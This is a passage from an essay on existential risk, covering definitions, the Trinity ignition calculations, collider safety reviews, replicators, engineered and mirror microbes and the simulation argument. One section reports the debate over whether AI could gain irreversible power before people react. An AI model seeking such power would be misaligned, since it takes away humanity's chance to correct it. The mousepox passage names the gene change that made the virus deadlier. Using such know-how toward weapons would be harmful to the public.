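The definitions can conflict when a dictatorship has a 1 percent chance of being overthrown, a case that Greaves also uses. Suppose a free future is worth 100, permanent dictatorship 5 and extinction 0. At first, humanity has an 80 percent chance of a free future and a 20 percent chance of early extinction. Then a dictator takes over the world.

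| | Before the takeover | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible future | 100 | 100 |
| Expected value | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95 |

The takeover leaves the best possible future as good as before, so it is not a catastrophe if potential means the value of that future. If potential means expected value, the takeover is a catastrophe even at the 90 percent threshold, because expected value has fallen by about 93 percent. If the chance of overthrow were 30 percent, expected value would fall to 33.5, a loss of about 58 percent, and the takeover would be a catastrophe at the 50 percent threshold but not at 90 percent.

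### Before and after the fact

Expected value is a before-the-fact measure, because it depends on what seems likely when the event happens. Greaves also considers an after-the-fact definition, which counts the value humanity actually loses. On that definition, nobody could be sure the takeover was a catastrophe while any hope of overthrow remained. The ten-year empire would not count as a catastrophe, however hopeless things looked in its first year.

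On the after-the-fact approach, helping a stranger across the road could also turn out to be an existential catastrophe. It slightly changes the timing of other events, and so perhaps which people are later born. If one of them became a permanent world dictator, helping the stranger would have been the catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not absurd, since nobody could have predicted the result and the possibility gives nobody a reason to stop helping strangers.

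One difficulty with before-the-fact definitions is that discovering a catastrophe can seem to be a second catastrophe. If a dictatorship secretly made its rule permanent and the public found out years later, the discovery would make the future look much worse, although it would only reveal what had already happened. Greaves therefore asks what difference the discovery itself would make. It would not make the dictatorship permanent, so it is not a catastrophe.

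In a 2024 paper in *The Monist*, Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the "permanent loss" of a large share of humanity's expected value, though she presents this as one reasonable choice among several. She calculates expected value using the probabilities that the available evidence supports, whereas Cotton-Barratt and Ord used objective probabilities. She includes "permanent" to exclude an unrealistic case in which a sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people, after which life returns to normal. The suffering could be as bad as extinction, so someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might well want to count it. Requiring permanence also seems to bring back an old difficulty, since a dictatorship that people might overthrow may not be permanent.

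### The definition in American law

The United States Congress adopted a much narrower definition in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which it passed in December 2022 as part of a large defence bill. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines "existential risk" as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), which Senators Portman and Peters had introduced in June, defined it as "the risk of human extinction".

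Congress thus kept only the extinction half of Bostrom's definition and applied it to humans rather than to intelligent life. Read literally, the Act would even cover humans gradually evolving into the better species that Torres imagined.

The Act classes disasters that leave survivors as "global catastrophic risk", the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilization worldwide. It has no separate term for permanent harm, so a tyranny that never ended would fall in the same category as a disaster from which civilization recovered in a few decades. The Act also requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on these dangers. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, assessed six of them: artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

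Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised in 2015 that people who mean only extinction should say "extinction risk", because that term is easier to understand. It would have suited the Act better.

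## The first atomic test and the argument against trial and error

Bostrom called the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, the first man-made existential risk. Some of the physicists who built the bomb had worried that its heat might start nuclear fusion in the air, which could then spread through the whole atmosphere. If they wrongly judged the test safe, nobody would be left to correct the mistake, so they had to settle the question by calculation. Physicists faced a similar problem in 1999, when a new particle collider was about to open. Bostrom thought that people could not rely on trial and error with any existential risk.

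### Igniting the atmosphere

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they normally fuse only in extremely hot gas, where they collide at great speed. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Edward Teller calculated that an atomic explosion might make the air hot enough for runaway fusion. He took the problem to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. Bethe soon concluded that runaway fusion could not happen.

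Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the test. They compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy to radiation. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, but they also pass energy to electrons. The electrons radiate this energy when they swerve past nuclei, and the radiation escapes because air is so transparent to it. If the air loses energy faster than it gains it at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

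The three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger where they were unsure of a quantity. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse every time they collided with enough energy to overcome their repulsion, and that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most energetic reaction likely to be common. Even with these assumptions, energy losses always exceeded the gains. At lower temperatures, radiation removed energy thousands of times faster than fusion supplied it. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at its narrowest the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains.

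The margin became that narrow only at more than 100 billion degrees, while the centre of an atomic explosion reaches tens of millions. The bomb would also have had to heat a very large volume of air. The helium nuclei that fusion produces travel about 57 metres through air before giving up their energy, so they would escape from a smaller fireball and cool it. To heat a sphere of that radius sufficiently, a bomb would have had to split about 1.5 million kilograms of material with perfect efficiency, and the Trinity bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a summary in which the physicists put the necessary size of the bomb at more than 1,000 cubic metres.

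They still allowed a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and they recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, showed that no explosion could ignite the Earth's atmosphere or oceans. Even if the oceans held twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

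The novelist Pearl Buck gave a much less reassuring account in 1959. She reported that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, had resolved to stop if the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculations had put it slightly lower. The Cambridge physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report gives no probability and no results from which to derive one. When he asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". The figure was still circulating on 31 May 2001, when Clark (2001) repeated it on the Extropians mailing list in *Re: Igniting the atmosphere ref* but could not remember where he had heard it. Bostrom had announced his draft on the same list less than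 three weeks earlier.

Although the bomb could never have ignited the atmosphere, Bostrom judges a risk by what people know at the time, so the size of this risk depended on how good the physicists' calculations were. It was greatest when Teller first raised the problem and had become very small by the morning of the test, though perhaps not zero. Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that Trinity had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because their conclusions in July had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, was so stunned by the length of the flash that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

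### The collider reviews

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would collide gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. People worried about three possible disasters. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might push empty space into a state of lower energy, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which could turn every nucleus it absorbed into more strange matter until it consumed the planet.

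*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek had publicly called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but his comments set off a surge of inquiries from journalists. Brookhaven's director then asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the dangers. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concluded that well-established physics firmly excluded all three scenarios. A strangelet could be dangerous only if strange matter was stable, small lumps of it lasted long enough, the lumps had a negative charge that attracted nuclei, and the collider could make them. They thought each condition unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to believe the last two.

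Jaffe and colleagues also used evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with one another and with other matter for billions of years. They cited an estimate that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth. If such collisions could destroy empty space, one of them would almost certainly have done so already. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing that number by 10⁴⁷ gives an upper limit of about 2 in 10³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would destroy empty space.

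The same argument is weaker for strangelets. The Moon has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei in cosmic rays and iron nuclei on its surface. In those collisions a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, so any strangelet produced would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up in its next collision. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly enough to survive.

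Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to close this gap. Cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on in space, where they could also make slow strangelets. These would drift into the gas clouds that form stars and eventually destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare. Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years.

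This argument also has a gap. If strangelets decayed after more than about a ten-millionth of a second, those made in space would disappear before they reached a star, while one made at RHIC might last long enough to start the disaster. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged this but said their case rested on theory and did not need the astronomical evidence. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several more ways the astronomical limits could fail, none of which affected the theoretical arguments.

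### How safe is safe enough?

In his 2003 article, Kent asked whether the astronomical limits would be reassuring even if they were correct. Dar and colleagues had put the chance of disaster over ten years below 1 in 50 million. With six billion people on Earth, a risk at that limit means 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The claim about 500 million years was also wrong, because at the stated limit the Earth would have a less than even chance of surviving that long.

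The first version of the Brookhaven review was even more careless. It claimed "a comfortable margin of error" for limits as weak as 1 in 10,000. After Kent objected, the authors removed the phrase and said they would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the first version had already helped secure the government's permission to start the collider.

Kent's figure of 120 deaths was the upper limit allowed by the evidence from space, not a prediction, and he noted that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. His criticism does not weaken the theoretical case, but it shows that the reviewers had no agreed standard for how much risk they could impose on everyone else.

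Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a formula for the problem that Bostrom later raised, that a very low estimate of a risk may rest on a flawed analysis. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Scientists' estimates leave out the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. The argument about exploding stars, for example, has around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far greater than the risk the argument was meant to bound.

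Experts do make such mistakes when lives are at stake. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as unimportant. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The RHIC safety case also had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a destroyed planet would have no observers.

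Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. If society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 deaths, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the experiment would be acceptable only when the chance of disaster given a flaw was below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

Nobody had justified a higher estimate of the risk either. A mistake in a safety argument removes a reason for confidence, but it does not make the experiment dangerous. After correcting the flaw they had found, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The strongest lesson from Ord and colleagues is that scientists should use several independent arguments, so that one error cannot undo the whole case. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano did this in 2008 for black holes at the Geneva collider. They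 argued that any black holes would evaporate. Black holes that did not evaporate would keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones without harm. Even if the black holes lost their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

### Why Bostrom rejects trial and error

Bostrom thought that existential risks in general require this kind of advance work. His main argument runs as follows:

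1. People manage familiar dangers by trial and error. They see what happens, limit the damage and do better next time.
2. This works only if people survive a failure and can use what they have learned.
3. After an existential disaster, nobody can do that.
4. People must therefore anticipate such disasters and prevent the first one, even if prevention has high economic and moral costs.

People cannot learn from an existential disaster, so waiting for one is a bad plan. But it does not follow that they can foresee the right dangers or that their precautions will do more good than harm, and the conclusion depends on both.

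Bostrom gave three other reasons why these risks are hard to manage. The first is that people's instincts and institutions developed in response to disasters that left survivors, such as epidemics, world wars and the Chernobyl accident. People may find it hard to fear something that has never happened. He called even the worst of those disasters "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", a phrase that Beard and Torres later adapted for the title of their history.

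Even institutions with relevant experience can ignore a warning. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) recalls the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make the booster seals fail. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, whereas its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Seven people died, but NASA could investigate the accident and redesign the boosters. A similar misjudgement about an existential risk would leave no opportunity to investigate.

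Bostrom's next reason is that protection from existential risk is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it, including people who contribute nothing, so markets and individual countries tend to provide too little. His last reason is that an existential disaster harms future generations. The size of that harm depends on how much their welfare counts. If people discount the future by 1 percent a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about 1/21,000 of a life today. Kent, who saw no reason to discount, estimated that destroying the Earth would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives. When he included those lives, he made his limit on acceptable risk ten million times stricter, lowering it from 1 in 10¹⁵ a year to 1 in 10²².

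### What people can still learn

Bostrom conceded in an endnote that people have experienced milder versions of some existential disasters. For example, small asteroids hit the Earth more often than large ones, and their frequency helps astronomers estimate the chance of a large impact. But he thought most of the serious risks had no such precedent. Ord and colleagues suggest that if a method for estimating the chance of a rare catastrophe also predicts smaller, more common accidents, researchers can check the method by comparing those predictions with what happens.

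Both ideas soften the claim that there is no opportunity to learn from errors. People can learn a good deal from errors that resemble an existential disaster on a smaller scale, but a small disaster may differ from a large one in the way that matters. A flood or a local famine shows how a country recovers with outside help, which would not be available after a global collapse.

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected dangers and recover from them. He objected to rules that forbid people to try something new until they can prove it harmless, because such rules also block discoveries that would make people safer and use up resources on predicted dangers that may never arrive. He thought people learn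 to avoid large risks by taking many small ones. He favoured anticipation mainly where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

Resilience requires survivors, so Wildavsky's argument does not refute the claim that nobody can learn from extinction. It is more damaging to the assumption that people can foresee what will threaten them. Bostrom ranked "something unforeseen" above asteroids and natural disease, and nobody can take specific precautions against a danger they have not imagined. Resilience can help, since stored food, remote refuges and preserved knowledge might allow some people to survive many different disasters. By contrast, the question of whether the atomic test would ignite the atmosphere was unusually well suited to anticipation. The physicists knew which reaction to fear and understood the forces involved, and they could have cancelled the test.

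Crunches and shrieks leave survivors, who might learn from the error but could not correct it. People living under a permanent world dictatorship might understand how it came to power, and survivors of a collapse might know that their ancestors had burned all the easily reached coal. Bostrom's claim therefore needs a small change to say that an existential disaster removes the chance to use the lesson, whether or not anyone is left to learn it. Some crunches and shrieks might also develop slowly, and trial and error could still work until the outcome became permanent.

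### The dispute over AI

People now have much the same argument about artificial intelligence. Price wrote in 2023 that new risks do not give people "the luxury of learning by trial and error". He criticised an editorial in *Nature* that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday. He thought the heavier burden of proof lay on those who wanted to set the concern aside, because dismissing a real threat would do far more harm than taking a false one seriously.

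Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the case against trial and error more strongly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that developers can study and correct the failures of today's systems. But they argue that developers can test their safety methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on AI strong enough to do so. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs. They want an international halt to developing superintelligence.

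The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a position closer to Wildavsky's in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. That would give people time to notice and respond to failures. They recommend resilience, including whistleblower protection and better incident reporting. They also warn that confining powerful AI to a few organisations would create single points of failure.

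Neither pair denies that extinction would rule out a second attempt. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that the first disastrous failure would be global and irreversible, since they do not expect an AI system to gain that much power before people can react. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute that lessons from weaker systems will still hold for much stronger ones. The record so far cannot settle the disagreement, because every failure that developers have corrected was necessarily one they were able to correct.

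In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the American government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that the Manhattan Project had gone ahead even though its scientists thought they might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere, and he feared that competition with China would lead people to take similar risks with AI. The physicists were actually worried about nitrogen, and had persuaded themselves before the test that it would not ignite. Their calculations showed that the reaction would die out even if they exaggerated every uncertain quantity, but nobody has yet produced a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

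## Self-replicating machines and engineered viruses

Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the bangs. Machines that copy themselves could spread from a small start over the whole Earth, like the self-sustaining reaction that worried Teller. Physicists in 1945 could calculate whether nitrogen would burn, but nobody could be nearly as sure about machines that did not yet exist.

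Bostrom described self-replicating robots the size of bacteria that could feed on dirt or other organic matter. They might eat the biosphere, poison it, burn it or block out the sunlight. One malicious person could cause human extinction by releasing them, because the attacker would have to build only the first few.

### How fast the copies could multiply

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, had tried to quantify this danger in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He estimated that the smallest suitable machine would contain about 70 million atoms and weigh about as much as the smallest living cell. It might copy itself in 100 seconds, whereas the fastest bacteria need at least 15 minutes. He calculated that the world's living things contain enough carbon for about 1.2 trillion tonnes of such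 machines.

If every machine copies itself every 100 seconds, and nothing slows them down, a single machine reaches roughly that total after 109 doublings.

| Doublings | Time | Total mass of machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg |
| 60 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2 kg |
| 80 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2,100 tonnes |
| 100 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 2 billion tonnes |
| 109 | 3 hours 2 minutes | 1.1 trillion tonnes |

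The machines would do almost all of the damage in the last seventeen minutes. Before then, they would have used only about 0.1 percent of the carbon.

Freitas then worked out what would slow the machines down. Drifting on the wind, they would need about a month to spread around the world from one place, although an attacker could avoid this delay by releasing them in many places at once. They might also run short of sulphur, because existing designs required it and living things contain little of it. In the worst case, this shortage would make copying 41 times slower.

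Heat is a more serious limit. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of machinery would give off about 100 megajoules, roughly as much as burning two kilograms of petrol. If the machines worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster machines would give off heat faster, so satellites could detect them sooner.

The process could take less than 20 months, because someone trying to kill everyone might not care how hot the Earth became. By Freitas's figures, if the average temperature rose to the boiling point of water, the last doubling would take about 12 days. The heat would have killed most living things by then. By his calculation, a three-hour catastrophe is very unlikely, but people would still have to notice the machines in time and have a way to stop them.

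### Attack and defence

Bostrom thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than a defence against it. The defence he had in mind was Drexler's "active shield", a worldwide system of tiny machines that would work like an immune system. If the weapon came first, people could protect themselves only by keeping the technology out of the wrong hands until the shield was ready. He expected this to be harder than controlling nuclear weapons, because the makers of replicators would not need rare isotopes or large factories that inspectors could identify.

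Freitas was more optimistic. He pointed out that defenders could stockpile machines in advance, and that those machines, unlike the attackers, would not have to copy themselves and hide at the same time. Disabling a complex machine also usually takes less effort than building one. However, he accepted that only the advantage of preparing in advance would fully remain once the attackers stopped copying themselves and concentrated on destruction.

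That preparation could be enormous. In one of his examples, defensive machines inspect every cell of every plant, animal and fungus on Earth about once a year. This would take about 10²¹ machines, though together they would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres.

Members of the Extropians mailing list argued about this in May 2000. Hal Finney objected that the defence Freitas described would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that gray goo, a popular name for runaway replicators, could have destroyed the world many times over before anyone built it. Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed with him in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*. Robert Bradbury replied that existing sensors could already detect very small hot spots. But the machines would also have to be removed, which a satellite cannot do. Finney's objection therefore supports Bostrom's claim that there would be a dangerous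 gap, at least for defences as elaborate as Freitas's.

Joy worried instead that a shield might malfunction and attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Ralph Merkle thought effective defences were feasible but would take significant effort, and that attempts to block research would mainly delay the responsible groups who might build them. Bostrom also wanted the defences to come first.

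### Arms races between states

Even a shield that stopped terrorists would not prevent a war between states. Here Bostrom followed Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, who argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that nanotechnology would make relations between rival powers unstable in two ways. Arms races would be unstable because a country could gain a significant advantage by building weapons faster than its rival, so both would have a reason to speed up. Nanotechnology would also make crises unstable by giving a significant advantage to whichever side moved first, so both would have a reason not to wait.

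Gubrud's argument depends on the same doubling. He suggested that self-copying factories might double in number every 15 minutes. A country that started 15 minutes after its rival would then have half as many factories, a country that started an hour late would have a sixteenth as many, and one that started two hours late would have 1/256 as many. He thought a lead of even a few to one might be enough for a surprise attack to succeed. By contrast, a country with somewhat fewer nuclear missiles than its enemy can still deter an attack if enough of them would survive to destroy the enemy's cities.

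The race would slow when the factories began to run out of materials, possibly within hours, but Gubrud did not expect this to bring safety. By then the oceans and nearby space would be full of opposing weapons at very close range, which would reduce the time the victim of a surprise attack had to respond.

This danger differs from that of a lone attacker releasing robots that eat the biosphere. Gubrud dismissed one popular idea for a replicating weapon, a germ that kills people with particular DNA, as dangerous to its makers, probably easy to defend against and useless against an enemy whose machines did the fighting. He worried mainly about replicators that stayed in factories and made other weapons in huge numbers. Bostrom put both dangers under one heading, which may help explain why that heading came first. The fact that people could see the arms race coming did not reassure him, since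 they had also predicted the nuclear one.

### Why accidents came lower

Bostrom placed gray goo, the accidental version of the disaster, only sixth. He thought responsible engineers could prevent it by avoiding self-copying altogether, keeping the machines in sealed containers, making them depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, or designing them so that almost any copying error would stop them from working. Freitas added that a machine able to consume all kinds of living matter would be very hard to build even on purpose, and was highly unlikely to arise solely by accident.

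A malicious designer would leave these precautions out, and an army might too. Bostrom compared nanotechnology with nuclear power, which people could in principle limit to reactors that have no chance of destroying the planet. In practice, states also built nuclear weapons and kept them ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental war possible. He noted that a government might deliberately make its weapons harder to control, because an enemy may take a threat more seriously if nobody can be sure of stopping it.

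### The mousepox experiment

An engineered virus, which Bostrom ranked fifth, was a much less speculative danger. He could point to an experiment the year before in which Australian scientists had accidentally made a mouse virus far more deadly.

Jackson, Ramsay and colleagues were trying to control mice as pests. According to Nowak, in *Killer virus*, they wanted to use the mousepox virus to carry a mouse egg protein into the animals, so that the mice would make antibodies against their own eggs and become infertile. They added a gene for a natural immune-system molecule, hoping to increase the antibody response, but the gene also shut down the part of the immune system that kills infected cells. In *Expression of mouse interleukin-4 by a recombinant ectromelia virus* (2001), they reported that mice genetically resistant to mousepox became acutely ill and that many died. Recently immunised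 mice died too.

Bostrom gave the death rates as 100 percent for unvaccinated mice and 50 percent for vaccinated ones. These match Nowak's article, which reported that all the animals died within nine days and that a vaccine protected only half of the mice exposed to the altered virus. The scientists' own abstract contains no percentages, and *Dual-use decision making* reports instead that the virus killed all of the vaccinated mice but only 60 percent of the genetically resistant ones. The first test used only ten mice, according to Cohen (2002) in *Designer Bugs*. A virus that killed only three-quarters of such mice would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of killing all ten. The altered virus was clearly very deadly, but its exact death rates are uncertain.

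The result alarmed people because mousepox is closely related to smallpox. Mousepox does not affect humans, but Bostrom reported a suspicion that a similar change would make smallpox more deadly. BioCentury's *Mouse contraceptives gone bad* (2001), however, called the lethal result unsurprising to anyone who knew immunology and expressed doubt that genetic engineering would soon become an efficient way to make weapons of mass destruction.

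Bostrom was also troubled that the work had appeared so quickly in an open journal, and he could not see how anyone would keep such findings secret, however dangerous they were. Nowak reports that the researchers consulted Australia's defence department before publishing, and that Jackson wanted to warn other scientists how easily they might do the same thing. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the Australian government thought publication was safer partly because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the risk.

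Even a very deadly virus is less likely than Bostrom's self-replicating machines to kill everyone. A virus can multiply only inside living cells, so it might never reach isolated groups, and some people might be resistant. Machines that ate all organic matter would leave any survivors with no food. But an attacker would first have to invent such a machine, while viruses already exist and copy themselves.

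### How the ranking has aged

Bostrom's ranking of these two dangers now looks wrong, at least for the near future. Nobody has publicly demonstrated an assembler, let alone one that can survive in the wild. Scientists can move single atoms with the tip of a microscope and fold DNA into tiny moving devices, but these devices do not build copies of themselves from natural materials. Kosal, in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, found that the predicted new class of weapons had yet to appear. RAND's 2024 assessment of catastrophic risks for the American government included pandemics but not nanotechnology.

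Drexler also changed his emphasis. In 1986 he had warned that artificial "bacteria" could reduce the biosphere to dust within days, and that a simple laboratory accident could be the cause. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that manufacturers would not need free-living replicators, because small factories with fixed machinery could make the same products. These factories could not move about or feed on natural materials. Drexler and Phoenix favored banning anything like a dangerous replicator, but they worried more about countries using nanotechnology to make other weapons. This is close to Gubrud's view, and it suggests that the arms race was the stronger part of Bostrom's case.

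Bostrom's reasoning about replicators also fits a more recent biological danger, mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things generally use only one. Natural proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Immune systems might fail to detect it because they recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it.

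In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Nobel Prize winners, warned against making mirror bacteria (Scientific American, *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, thought such an organism was probably at least a decade away. The 300-page technical report published with their article, summarised by McCarty and Moorhouse in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, warned that mirror bacteria could spread quickly around the world, cause fatal infections in humans and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction.

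A mirror bacterium would multiply much more slowly than gray goo and would not eat everything. But it would copy itself and have few natural enemies, and a small release might be enough to spread it worldwide. Making one might also be easier than protecting every person, animal and crop from it. The same features led Bostrom to fear a period of vulnerability. He was right to look for them, although he expected them to appear in machines before living things.

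Bostrom's reasons for ranking accidents below malice apply less readily to engineered microbes. He assumed that engineers could build machines unable to mutate or live in the wild, but bacteria evolve, and many already live there. The scientists who engineered the mousepox virus meant no harm. Adamala and colleagues did not trust built-in safeguards and recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe.

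A ban on mirror bacteria may hold better than the bans Bostrom doubted, because there is no established market for them and scientists warned about them before anyone had made any. According to *Mirror Bacteria Report Call for a Global Discussion About Possible Risks* (2024), several of the scientists planned meetings for 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in France, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore to examine the findings and discuss how to prevent the danger.

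## The shutdown of a simulated world

Bostrom considered the possibility that the world is a computer simulation and that whoever runs it may switch it off. He ranked this third among the bangs, just behind nuclear war and above engineered viruses. He knew that including it might look frivolous, but he had recently argued that the simulation hypothesis deserves a significant probability, and he thought it would be "intellectually dishonest" to leave shutdown out until someone refuted that argument.

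That is a reason to list shutdown, but not to rank it third. The ranking requires both that people today have a substantial chance of living in a simulation and that its operators are fairly likely to end it, and Bostrom's argument supports only the first claim.

### The simulation argument

Bostrom (2001) circulated the argument as a manuscript, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, which *The Philosophical Quarterly* published in 2003. The argument concerns ancestor simulations, in which an advanced civilization recreates its own past or variations on it. The simulated people are conscious and cannot tell that their world is artificial.

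Bostrom assumed that consciousness does not require a biological brain, so a computer that carried out the right processes would be conscious. He estimated that a posthuman civilization could use the resources of one planet to build a computer that could simulate the mental lives of everyone in human history in one second, with less than a millionth of its power. The simulation would need only enough detail to convince the people inside that it was real, not every atom.

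The next step is to count people. Let p be the fraction of human-level civilizations that reach posthumanity, q the fraction of those that run ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each of these runs. If an average of H people live in a civilization before it dies out or becomes posthuman, there are p × q × N × H simulated people for every H unsimulated ones. H cancels, and the fraction of people who live in simulations is

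F = pqN / (pqN + 1).

Suppose 0.1 percent of civilizations reach posthumanity, 1 percent of those run simulations, and each of these runs a million. Then pqN = 0.001 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10. There are ten simulated people for every unsimulated one, so F is 10/11, or about 91 percent. The result depends heavily on N:

| Simulations per simulating civilization (N) | Simulated people per unsimulated person | Fraction simulated (F) |
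|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 million | 10 | 91% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 99.99% |

The planet-sized computer could run a million simulations in about a second, so Bostrom expected N to be enormous. F can then be small only if p or q is extremely close to zero.

The last step is what Bostrom called a bland indifference principle. If 91 percent of people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and nothing we know tells us which group we belong to, we should be 91 percent confident that we do too. He concluded that at least one of three statements is true:

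1. Humanity is very likely to die out before it becomes posthuman.
2. Hardly any posthuman civilizations run many ancestor simulations.
3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

More than one can be true. In the example above, 99.9 percent of civilizations never become posthuman, and yet most people live in simulations.

Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) explained in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* that the formula was flawed because H cancels only if the civilizations that run simulations had about as many people beforehand as those that do not. Suppose one civilization dies out after 999 billion people have lived, while another becomes posthuman after only 1 billion and simulates its history 100 times. The formula gives F as 98 percent. But the simulations contain 100 billion people and the two real histories contain 1,000 billion, so the true figure is about 9 percent.

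Bostrom and Kulczycki offered two repairs. One is to assume that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor, and they showed that a limit of one million is enough. If simulating civilizations typically had 100 billion people beforehand, the others would need more than 100 million billion each to break the argument, which would take a steady population of 20 billion about 100 million years. The other repair compares only people at the same point in history, such as the person whose birth was the billionth closest to the invention of the one-megahertz processor. Each history contains at most one such person, however long it lasts.

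*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* reports further mistakes in both repairs, which its author found while trying to formalize them in logic. The corrected versions still work, but the author considers them much less impressive. Bostrom listed shutdown as a risk because the simulation argument had not been refuted, and the errors critics have found so far are ones that he or others could fix.

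### From simulation to shutdown

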